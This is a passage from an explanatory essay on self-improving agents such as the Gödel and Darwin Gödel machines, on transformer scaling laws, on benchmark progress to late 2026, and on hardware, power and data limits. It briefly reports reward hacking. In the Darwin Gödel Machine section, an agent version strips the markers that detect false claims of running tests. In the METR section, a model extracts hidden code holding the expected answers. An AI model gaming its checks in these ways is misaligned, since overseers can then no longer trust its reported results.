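The test problems have otherwise stayed small. Kim and Lee designed an agent, AIQI, that applies universal induction directly to the total reward that follows each action, without modelling its environment or planning. This makes it closer to DQN than to AIXI. In 2026 they compared a computable version with MC-AIXI-CTW on rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4×4 grid, three of the problems from the original paper.

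Some supporters argued in online debates that MC-AIXI-CTW was already a general intelligence, though a very poor one, and that only engineering work remained. Critics replied that AI researchers had always promised to scale up weak general systems and had never managed it. The success of neural networks has since refuted that claim as a general rule, but it still fairly describes the direct approximations, which came to handle larger tasks mainly because people supplied better features and models.

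### The Gödel machine

All these agents run a fixed program. In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a machine that could rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. He called it the Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose work on statements that refer to themselves inspired it.

A Gödel machine divides its time between an ordinary problem-solving program and a search for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its current software, its goal and what is known about the environment. The machine replaces its code only when it has proved that switching to the new code now will yield a higher expected reward than continuing to run the old code.

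To meet this condition, the machine must prove that switching to the new code now is better than keeping the old code and continuing to search. Suppose it has a million steps left and earns a point every 100 steps, for a total of 10,000. It finds a program that earns a point every 80 steps and takes 1,000 steps to install, which would bring the total to about 12,490. But if the machine kept searching, it might soon find a program that would bring the total to 13,000, and its proof has to take this possibility into account. Schmidhuber concluded that every rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms, because the machine has already compared it with waiting for a better one.

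The initial problem-solving program can be anything, and Schmidhuber suggested that it could be AIXItl. The machine would then run AIXItl until it found a proof that another program was better. But proofs about AIXItl's future behaviour would be very hard to find, and until the machine found one it would be as slow as AIXItl.

No one has built a full Gödel machine, mainly because of the proof condition. Programmers can prove that a new sorting routine is faster than an old one, but it is far harder to prove that a change to a neural network will improve its results on pictures it hasn't seen, because those results depend on facts about the world that nobody has written down as axioms. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a robot has to find petrol in unknown surroundings, and the axioms assume that the speed prior describes those surroundings. This makes the expected reward computable, but a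 proof would still have to cover every environment that the prior allows and weight each one correctly. The time needed to find a proof by blind search grows exponentially with the proof's length, as it does for AIXItl.

Gödel's incompleteness theorem sets another limit, because any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore has to pass over some improvements, however much time it has. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff identified a related difficulty in 2013. If the new code will also act on proofs, the machine should ideally first prove that whatever the new code proves is true. But a consistent system can't prove in general that its own proofs are reliable, so a machine that required this guarantee could accept only successors that use weaker axioms than its own.

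### Replacing proof with tests

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang and colleagues at the University of British Columbia and Sakana AI published in May 2025, drops the proofs. It is a coding agent, which means a program that lets a language model read files, edit them and run commands. It keeps an archive of different versions of itself and repeats four steps:

1. Pick a version from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
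2. Have a language model study the version's failures and suggest a change.
3. Let the version edit its own code to make the change.
4. Test the new version on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

Versions with lower scores stay in the archive because they may lead to better ones later. The process resembles biological evolution, with the language model generating mutations and the test results guiding selection.

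Over 80 rounds, the program's score rose from 20% to 50% on part of SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The program gave itself better tools for viewing and editing files, and began producing several solutions and choosing among them. Zhang and colleagues also tested one version without the archive and another in which a fixed program made the changes. Both improved less. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

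Tests are easier to cheat than proofs. Zhang and colleagues tried to use the method to stop the agent from claiming to have run tests when it hadn't. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect false claims.

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that SWE-bench Verified, the checked version of SWE-bench, was no longer a good measure of coding ability. It had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

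These faults cast more doubt on the final score of 50% than on the gain of 30 points. The run began and ended with the same language model and tests, so faulty tests and remembered solutions affected both scores. However, better tools may have helped the model use solutions it remembered. Zhang and colleagues also picked the best version using the same tasks on which they reported its score, which favours lucky versions. But with 200 tasks, the typical error from chance is about 3.5 points, so luck alone can't explain the gain.

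The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which Wenyi Wang, Schmidhuber and others published in October 2025, changes how the program picks a version to build on. A version with a high score doesn't always have good descendants, so the method rates each version by the test results of all its descendants. On 60 SWE-bench tasks it scored 56.7%, against 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine, and used less than half the processor time. The difference in scores is only two tasks, so the saving in time is the stronger result.

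Rating a version by its descendants restores part of Schmidhuber's original idea. A Gödel machine evaluates a rewrite by everything that will follow from it, including later rewrites, whereas the Darwin Gödel Machine mostly rates a version by its current performance. Wang and colleagues proved that, under simplifying assumptions, a machine with access to the true value of the descendant-based rating could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. In practice, the machine can only estimate this rating from a limited number of tests, so it cannot guarantee that a rewrite is an improvement.

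Both programs still edit the code that does the editing, as Schmidhuber intended, but neither changes the weights of the language model that proposes and writes the edits. They improve the tools around a model that others trained by scaling, whereas a Gödel machine could in principle replace every part of itself.

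## How scaling works and what it has produced

The language models that write the Darwin Gödel Machine's edits came from scaling. Engineers first scaled three quantities: the number of weights (also called parameters) in the network, the amount of text it learns from, and the computation used to train it. They measure text in tokens, which are the words and word fragments that a model predicts one at a time, and computation in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication.

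A transformer needs about two operations per weight to predict a token, and the training program needs about four more to work out how to change that weight. Training a network with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens therefore takes about

$$C=6ND$$

operations. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and learned from 300 billion tokens, which comes to about $3.2\times10^{23}$.

Since 2024, laboratories have also scaled reinforcement learning, which they apply after the network has learned to predict text. The model attempts problems, a program checks the results, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. In *Will scaling work?*, Patel (2023) wrote a debate between an imaginary believer in scaling and an imaginary sceptic. The believer argues that reinforcement learning works better with stronger models, because training has nothing to reward if the model never solves a problem, but can raise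 a success rate of one in a hundred to ten and then ninety. The sceptic answers that nobody has shown reinforcement learning adding abilities that the model didn't already have. Recent results in mathematics have weakened that objection since 2023, although stronger starting models also contributed to those results.

Laboratories also use more computation when a model answers. The model can write a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or produce many answers and choose one. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of including a right one. Producing many answers helps only if something can recognise the right one, so it works best in mathematics and programming, as reinforcement learning does.

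### Why gradient descent succeeds where enumeration fails

At each training step, gradient descent computes which way to move every weight. This lets engineers find good values for hundreds of billions of weights, whereas blind enumeration could never get far beyond 50-byte programs.

Training programs use backpropagation to find the right direction to change each weight. It starts from the error and works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find the directions for all the weights together. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice more. An engineer could instead change one weight slightly and run the network again, but doing this for a trillion weights would take a trillion runs.

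Training that only moves downhill can still get stuck, as a hiker who only descends may end up in a small hollow instead of the valley. This is less of a problem with a trillion weights, because a point is a hollow only if the loss rises in every direction, and one downward direction is enough to continue. There are also many equally good solutions, and training needs to find only one. Swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the network's output unchanged, so a layer of 1,000 units has about $10^{2567}$ equivalent arrangements.

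These explanations are plausible, but they don't guarantee that training will find weights that fit the data. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that deciding whether such weights exist is NP-complete even for a network of three simple units, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case.

Gradient descent also fails on some simple rules. Suppose the input is 100 bits, and the correct answer is 1 when a secret, randomly chosen subset of them contains an odd number of ones. A guess at the subset that is wrong by one bit still gives the right answer only half the time, the same as chance, so the error gives almost no hint of how to improve the guess. A program for this rule needs only about 100 bits to specify the subset, plus a constant, so Solomonoff induction would learn it with a total prediction loss of little more than that. Gradient descent works well on language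 and images because they contain many partial patterns, and learning each one reduces the error a little.

### The scaling law

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a transformer's loss falls along a smooth curve as its size, data and computation grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 networks of 70 million to 16 billion weights and reached a different conclusion about how best to use additional computation. According to *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, the best number of weights grows with computation $C$ as $C^{0.73}$ in Kaplan's analysis and as $C^{0.50}$ in Hoffmann's. With 100 times the computation, Kaplan's result implies making the network 29 times larger, while Hoffmann's implies making it ten times larger and training it on ten times the text.

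The same paper traces much of the disagreement to Kaplan's use of small networks and his decision to leave out the weights that turn tokens into numbers, which make up a large part of a small network. Hoffmann's advice has held up better, and his group summarised it in a formula for the loss:

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{a}}+\frac{B}{D^{b}}.$$

The constant $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited weights and data, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by having finite data. Researchers estimate all five constants from finished training runs, so $E$ applies only to the kind of network and the collection of text used in those runs.

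Hoffmann's published constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 240 runs from the positions and colours of dots in one of his graphs and fitted the formula again. Hoffmann's fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors instead of adding them, and rounding one exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the fit worse. The reported margins of error were also so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. In the new fit, $E$ is 1.8172, $A$ is 482.01 and $B$ is 2085.43, while the exponents $a$ and $b$ are 0.3478 and 0.3658. The loss is calculated with natural logarithms, so one unit equals about 1.44 bits.

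Hoffmann's group used its results to design Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table gives the formula's predictions for Chinchilla, for a model with GPT-3's dimensions, and for a model trained with 49 times as much computation as Chinchilla. GPT-3 was trained on different text, so its row gives only the formula's prediction for a model of that size trained on DeepMind's data.

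| Model | Weights | Tokens | Penalty for finite size | Penalty for finite data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's dimensions | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.0593 | 0.1321 | 2.0086 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| 49 times Chinchilla's computation | 515 billion | 9.3 trillion | 0.0407 | 0.0376 | 1.8955 |

Chinchilla has less than half of GPT-3's weights, but its larger training set lowers its loss by more than its smaller size raises it. Chinchilla's loss of 1.974 corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct token. With unlimited weights and data, this would rise only to 16%.

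### The price of halving the reducible loss

The two penalties together make up the reducible loss, the part that scaling can remove. For a fixed budget $C=6ND$, more weights mean fewer tokens, and the best balance is the point where a small shift in either direction no longer helps. Calculus puts it where

$$\frac{aA}{N^a}=\frac{bB}{D^b}.$$

The two penalties therefore keep the same ratio to each other as the budget grows. Combining this with $C=6ND$ gives $N\propto C^{b/(a+b)}$ and $D\propto C^{a/(a+b)}$, and putting either one back into its penalty gives

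$$L-E\;\propto\;C^{-ab/(a+b)}.$$

With the new constants, the exponent is $0.3478\times0.3658/0.7136\approx0.178$. Doubling the computation removes about 12% of the reducible loss, and halving that loss takes $2^{1/0.178}$, or about 49 times the computation. At the recent growth rate of fourfold a year, that increase takes about 2.8 years. The total loss then falls by only 4%, because most of it is the irreducible constant $E$.

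The figure of 49 is uncertain. It would be 88 with Hoffmann's own constants, and about 40 or 60 if both of the new exponents moved by one standard error in the same direction. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) also reported errors in how Besiroglu and colleagues read the data from the graph.

The formula may not have the best mathematical form. *Skaling* (2026) tests an alternative that, on one full data set, has about a third of the error when predicting results for networks larger than those used to fit it (0.47 against 1.48). For the most distant predictions on the same data, however, the error is nearly the same (2.32 against 2.46). Genewein and colleagues describe scaling laws as highly predictive over a limited range and mention cases where simple ones break down.

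### What the scaling law leaves out

A network can learn a new skill while its average loss over billions of tokens barely changes. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on arithmetic, and the probability the network gives the correct answer rises from 1% to 99%. Its average loss falls by only about 0.0005, far less than the uncertainty in the fitted constants, so nobody could tell from the loss curve that the network had learned arithmetic.

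Abilities can also appear suddenly while the loss changes smoothly. If a task requires 20 correct tokens in a row, a model that gets each one right 90% of the time completes the task in 12% of attempts. At 95% accuracy per token it succeeds in 36%, and at 99% in 82%. A test that counts only complete successes will show a jump even though accuracy per token improved steadily.

According to OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. But GPT-4 unexpectedly reversed a trend of larger models getting worse at a task about judging bets without the benefit of hindsight. Patel's sceptic describes an unexpected failure, in which a model that could name Tom Cruise's mother couldn't name her son when given only her name.

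### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

The scaling law predicts only loss, so the case for expecting scaling to produce general intelligence rests on other arguments. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton drew on the history of chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers built in what they knew, such as chess strategy or the way the vocal tract forms sounds. This helped at first, but progress levelled off until others overtook them with simpler methods and more computation. Sutton concluded that minds are too complicated to write down by hand, so researchers should build in only the methods by which a machine can discover that complexity.

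The scaling hypothesis, which the writer Gwern Branwen set out in 2020 after the release of GPT-3, goes further. It holds that once a network design is general enough, training larger versions of it on more varied data will produce increasingly general abilities, without a new theory of intelligence. Sutton doesn't fully agree. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he said that language models use huge amounts of computation but also absorb human knowledge from text, and that he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

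Biology offers some support for the hypothesis. Patel's believer cites the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel's finding that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size. If so, evolution may have reached human intelligence mainly by enlarging an existing design. But a neuron count can't rule out small changes in wiring that mattered a great deal.

Both arguments infer the future from past success, and a trend that nobody can explain may stop without warning. Computer processors' clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the mid-2000s because faster chips would have overheated. Patel's sceptic compares scaling to giving an aeroplane more jet fuel, which will never get it to the moon.

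The believer replies that technologies often work before anyone understands them. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling as engineers overcame each obstacle, though no law of physics required it to. He also asks why networks that had already acquired common sense and some reasoning should hit a barrier just before advanced reasoning.

The history of chips supports both sides, since clock speeds stalled while transistor counts kept rising. Similarly, the loss could keep falling after the abilities people want stop improving. A smooth curve is good evidence that the trend will continue for another step or two, but weaker evidence about a different quantity or a range a million times larger.

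Some of the sceptic's evidence is now out of date. In 2023 he pointed out that GPT-4 solved 1.7% of the software faults in SWE-bench and Claude 2 solved 4.8%. Less than two years later, the Darwin Gödel Machine solved 50% of a different subset of the benchmark. Patel himself thought there was a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would produce general intelligence by 2040.

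### The record to late 2026

The best-known measure of progress is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically need for tasks the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's researchers time skilled people on each task, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to show how the model's success rate falls as the human completion time rises. A model with a one-hour horizon may take only minutes to finish a task that takes people an hour.

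METR's figures rise from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The figures are not perfectly comparable, because a change METR made to its calculations in March 2026 lowered recent values by up to 20%. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR reported only "at least 16 hours" and warned that its tasks couldn't measure longer horizons reliably. If a model completes nearly every task in the collection, too few hard ones remain to locate the point where it would fail half the time.

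The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons of individual models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. But an error in those task times as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, so a model with an estimated horizon of 10 hours might really have one of 4 or 23 hours.

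Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts.

METR (2026) has also warned against overinterpreting very long horizons. All of its original tasks are self-contained, whereas most human work that lasts for months requires collaboration. A horizon of several months therefore wouldn't mean that a model could do a colleague's job for that long.

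*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next round of evidence in November. The update added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

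Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks. It estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, which puts models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 125.8, GPT-5 scored 150, and GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 167. The scale has no natural unit, so a rise of ten points has no obvious practical meaning. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's horizon at 80% success.

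Models have quickly reached near-perfect scores on some benchmarks. On FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, the best score was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI, a technology news site, reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch replaced and corrected part of the set after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, so the two scores come from different versions.

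ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles whose rules the model must work out from a few examples. Leading systems scored below 10% when the benchmark appeared in March 2025, and Google reported 77.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026. Scores on ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to ARC-AGI-2, can depend heavily on the software surrounding the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with neutral software and 99.9% with OpenAI's own.

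The most striking claim is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026, Zvi wrote in *AI #196*, an issue of his weekly newsletter, that Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved it, and that Anthropic had since shortened the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. A newsletter report is weak evidence for a result this important. The proof is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend.

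Everyday work is harder to automate than these scores suggest. Naam compared the benchmarks with records of real tasks inside AI companies, and found that models reached 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The horizons he extrapolated from the Capabilities Index were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. His OpenAI figure includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Benchmarks also favour tasks that a computer can mark.

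OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. On that evidence, the agents have a 50% horizon of hours but an 80% horizon of minutes. Their success rate also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. These are OpenAI's estimates of its own products, but they are easier to believe because they are less flattering than the benchmarks.

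### Size or better methods

Laboratories changed their methods while they enlarged their models, so their past results don't show the effect of size alone. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and investment about 2.5-fold, which together roughly account for the fourfold annual growth in training computation. Over the same period, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance fell about threefold a year, or sixfold by one recent estimate. Most of this fall came from many small improvements. Multiplying the growth in training computation by this gain in efficiency gives the growth in "effective compute", which Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate at tenfold a year.

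More computation accounts for about 56% of this growth, measured in doublings, at the threefold estimate and 44% at the sixfold one. Computation and better methods therefore each contribute roughly half, but the split can't be exact because the value of a better method often depends on the size of the model.

According to the scaling law, balancing weights and data saves some laboratories much more computation than others. At GPT-3's budget, a proper balance would reach the same predicted loss with about 40% less computation, a modest improvement. But a laboratory that kept using 300 billion tokens could never get the loss below 1.949, however large it made the network, while a balanced model would reach that level with 2.6 times Chinchilla's computation.

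Reinforcement learning complicates the split further because it is a new method that also uses computation. It may have caused a temporary burst of progress. If reinforcement learning starts at 1% of a training budget, a laboratory can multiply that amount by 100 while only doubling the total. After that, it can grow no faster than the whole budget.

AI systems now also help to develop their successors. METR investigated this at Anthropic in 2026 and estimated that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that AI's work in research could explain about 80% of the acceleration. If both central figures are right, AI assistance would account for about 40% of Anthropic's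 current pace.

That estimate is hard to check. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help competitors. According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration, but their analysis does not establish how much came from AI.

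Better public data would help separate these causes. Zvi reports in *AI #197* that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its base models has changed over time. A base model is a network before reinforcement learning, so its perplexity reflects only what it learned from predicting text. If laboratories also published how much computation they used to train each model, outsiders could compare the improvement with the scaling law and estimate how much came from better methods.

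## Physical and data limits on scaling

Training runs can keep growing fourfold a year only while chips get cheaper and companies spend more on them. Genewein and colleagues reached their estimate of tenfold yearly growth in effective compute by multiplying the rates for hardware, spending and algorithms, then rounding down:

$$1.5\times2.5\times3=11.25.$$

Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by 10 billion.

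Spending can't grow 2.5-fold a year for long. Tom's Hardware reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026. At that rate, their spending would reach about $28 trillion in four years, close to the annual output of the United States. The planned increase for 2026 was 1.77-fold. These budgets also pay for things other than AI hardware, but if AI spending grew 1.77-fold a year too, the product would fall from about 11 to 8.

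| What keeps growing | Effective compute per year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | ×11.25, rounded to 10 | ×10 billion |
| Spending and algorithms | ×7.5 | ×563 million |
| Hardware and algorithms | ×4.5 | ×3.4 million |
| Algorithms only | ×3 | ×59,000 |

If spending stops growing, effective compute still grows 4.5-fold a year. Genewein and colleagues conservatively assume that the cost of running a fixed task falls fourfold a year, so a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Flat spending would limit new training runs more. With a constant budget and no better algorithms, the 49-fold increase in computation that halves the reducible loss would take almost ten years instead of under three.

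The table treats the three factors as independent, which is probably too optimistic. Researchers find better algorithms partly by running experiments on more hardware, so a halt in spending would slow algorithmic progress too.

Genewein and colleagues list seven frictions that could slow progress:

- a shortage of good data
- demand for money, chips and energy that outgrows supply
- limits of neural networks themselves
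- research that gets harder as the field matures
- an inability to form new concepts
- a lack of tests for abilities beyond the human level
- a deliberate slowdown after accidents, misuse or public opposition

They consider the size of each an open question. As evidence that research is getting harder, they cite an estimate that sustaining the growth in transistors per chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, but they argue that AI could supply the extra researchers. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, a laboratory could run 18 times as many artificial researchers after about 15 months, or after 23 months if spending stayed constant. This assumes that AI can do the research, and the artificial researchers would still have to wait for their experiments to finish.

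### Electric power

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so a data centre needs power both to run them and to cool them. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2 as the largest AI data centre in operation, at about 946 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that a single cluster might use 100 gigawatts by about 2030, around a fifth of US electricity generation.

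An article in Nautilus objects that making much more of any advanced product requires making more of every component. On this view, 100-gigawatt clusters would require changes to the whole world economy, including new factories and permits. This is a good reason to doubt the predicted date. But if the largest data centre doubled its power every year, it would still reach 100 gigawatts in under seven years.

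Present chips use far more energy than Landauer's limit requires, so more efficient chips are possible. Companies can also spread a training run over several sites. Some propose data centres in orbit, although Genewein and colleagues warn that the rockets could damage the ozone layer and that crowded orbits would make collisions more likely.

### Chips and memory

An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed next to the processor. One company, TSMC, makes most of the leading processors, and three companies make nearly all of this memory. New factories take years to build, so a shortage of one part can delay everything else.

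The supply of AI chips has grown quickly so far. Fortune reported that Nvidia, the leading designer of these chips, had revenue of $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 2026, 106% more than a year earlier. Higher prices may account for some of that increase.

The chips also spend much of their time waiting for data. A leading chip in 2025 could perform roughly $4\times10^{15}$ operations and read roughly 8 trillion bytes from memory each second. A model with 100 billion one-byte weights needs about 200 billion operations to produce a token. At those speeds, the operations take about 0.05 milliseconds but reading the weights takes about 12.5 milliseconds, so the processor is idle more than 99% of the time.

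Serving many users at once reduces the waste, because the processor can read each weight once and use it for all of them. In this example, keeping the processor fully busy would take 250 simultaneous users, ignoring the extra memory each conversation needs.

During training, data must also move between chips, because thousands of them work on each step and must combine their results before the next step can begin. Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph estimated in 2024 that, in a three-month run, this traffic would start to lower efficiency significantly above about $10^{28}$ operations and make runs above about $10^{31}$ infeasible. The first threshold is 20 times the largest run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025, a gap that growth of fourfold a year would close in just over two years. They also noted that processing more examples per step, or using networks with fewer but wider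 layers, might allow much larger runs.

### Dettmers and his critics

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who developed widely used methods for running models with low-precision numbers, argues in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025) that physical limits on computation will prevent artificial general intelligence (AGI). He starts from the fact that computation takes place in physical space. A larger memory takes up more room, so its data are further from the processor and take longer to arrive. Smaller transistors make arithmetic much more efficient but help less with moving data, and memory now takes up almost all of a chip's area.

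Dettmers says that graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most networks, stopped improving in basic performance per dollar around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers could add only once, such as high-bandwidth memory, circuits for multiplying matrices, and number formats that shrank from 16 bits to 8 and then 4. Shorter numbers are faster to move and multiply, but he argues that going below 4 bits would bring only trade-offs. He expects improvements in how chips work together in racks to run out in 2026 or 2027.

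He then argues that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to provide much of that growth, but without further GPU improvements, costs must grow exponentially. In December 2025 he predicted that scaling could continue for one or two more years. His definition of AGI also includes physical work, so a machine that could do every office job would not meet it. He thinks the data needed to train robots are too expensive to collect.

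Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises a reply by Dan Fu, a vice-president at the company, which sells computing services for AI. Fu points out that leading training runs use about 20% of their chips' arithmetic capacity, and that models often use less than 10% when answering users. He also calls current models a lagging indicator, because companies trained them on older hardware and clusters of more than 100,000 new GPUs had yet to produce results.

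Dettmers and Fu debated each other on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (January 2026). Dettmers stressed the von Neumann bottleneck, the limited rate at which data can move between memory and processor, while Fu stressed the unused performance of current systems.

Fu's figures show that there is still room to grow, but not that growth can continue indefinitely. Raising training efficiency from 20% to 100% would give a factor of 5, and using 4-bit instead of 8-bit numbers might double that. The resulting factor of 10 equals about 20 months of fourfold annual growth. Like the gains on Dettmers's list, these can be made only once.

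Dettmers's claim about GPUs is not enough to support his conclusion. If hardware stopped improving, rising spending and better algorithms would still multiply effective compute by 7.5 each year at the rates Genewein and colleagues give. He therefore also has to claim that the transformer is close to the best possible design, which is hard to reconcile with a decade in which algorithms became about three times as efficient every year.

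The plateau he thought might be coming hasn't appeared so far. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose by 17 points in the 13 months between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, close to its earlier rate of about 15 points a year. But spending also rose steeply during that time, as one would expect from his argument about exponential costs.

### Steps that must run one after another

More chips don't help with a calculation in which each step needs the result of the one before. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with Sudoku. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time, but in a hard one each square depends on others, so extra people would mostly wait.

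They call a problem parallel if a circuit of reasonable width can solve it in a number of layers that grows no faster than a power of the logarithm of the input's size. For an input of a million symbols, the logarithm to base 2 is about 20, so 20 layers or 400 (20 squared) might be acceptable, but a million would not. They call every other problem inherently serial. Computer scientists believe, but have not proved, that some problems with efficient step-by-step solutions are inherently serial.

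One likely example of a serial problem is Rule 110, a pattern of black and white cells in which the three cells above a cell determine its colour. Eight short rules cover every case, but there is no known general way to find the millionth row without working through the rows before it. Liu and colleagues argue that predicting collisions between many objects is serial too, because billiard balls on a suitable table can simulate any computer.

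A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of consecutive steps for each token. It can do more by writing out its reasoning, since every new token passes through all the layers again. With 100 layers, 10,000 tokens of reasoning allow a million consecutive steps. Diffusion models also run their network repeatedly, removing noise over many rounds to produce an image, but Liu and colleagues proved that even unlimited rounds don't let them solve inherently serial problems if the network has a fixed number of layers.

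At 100 tokens a second, a chain of written reasoning a million tokens long takes nearly three hours, and doubling the number of chips won't halve that time. Reinforcement learning on long tasks has the same problem, because the training program can't reward an attempt until it is over. Liu and colleagues recommend building faster processors that move data less, as well as more parallel ones.

*10 quick takes about AGI* denies that complexity theory sets any practical bounds on AI, because its results mainly concern exact and fully general solutions to problems of ever-increasing size. Liu and colleagues partly agree. They say that many cases of a serial problem may have shortcuts, and that an approximate answer is often good enough.

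The brain is also evidence that the need to run steps in sequence won't keep machines below the human level. A neuron rarely fires more than a few hundred times a second, while a 100-layer transformer producing 100 tokens a second runs through 10,000 layers in that time. Running steps in sequence is more likely to limit how far machines can exceed human speed.

### The stock of human text

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the public stock of human text amounts to about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repeated use. They expected language models to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032.

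The scaling law gives a similar date. With the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, a balanced training run on 300 trillion tokens would take about $4\times10^{28}$ operations. That is about 80 times the largest run Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025, and fourfold annual growth would reach it in just over three years. The formula is uncertain at this scale because it was fitted to far smaller runs.

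The same formula suggests that running out of text would do little harm. At 300 trillion tokens, unlimited extra text would lower the loss by only another 0.011, compared with 0.075 for Chinchilla. But a model can learn a skill such as arithmetic while its loss falls by even less. The loss is also an average over all text, so it barely reflects specialised subjects on which people have written very little.

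Models can write more training text, but training them repeatedly on their own output can make them worse, and they lose rare knowledge first. If a phrase occurs once in a million sentences, a sample of 100,000 will probably miss it, and a model trained on that sample may never produce it.

Self-generated data are more useful when something improves or checks them before training. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its network suggested moves, a search explored where they led, and training taught the network to predict the search's better choices. The rules of the game determined who had won, so the program needed no human examples. Genewein and colleagues think simulations and interactions with users could provide data in a similar way. But outside games, mathematics and programming, answers are often hard to check, so they count the lack of good tests as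 a separate friction.

Dettmers has also shown how cheap artificial data can be. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026) describes how his group trains a small model to work on a particular company's software:

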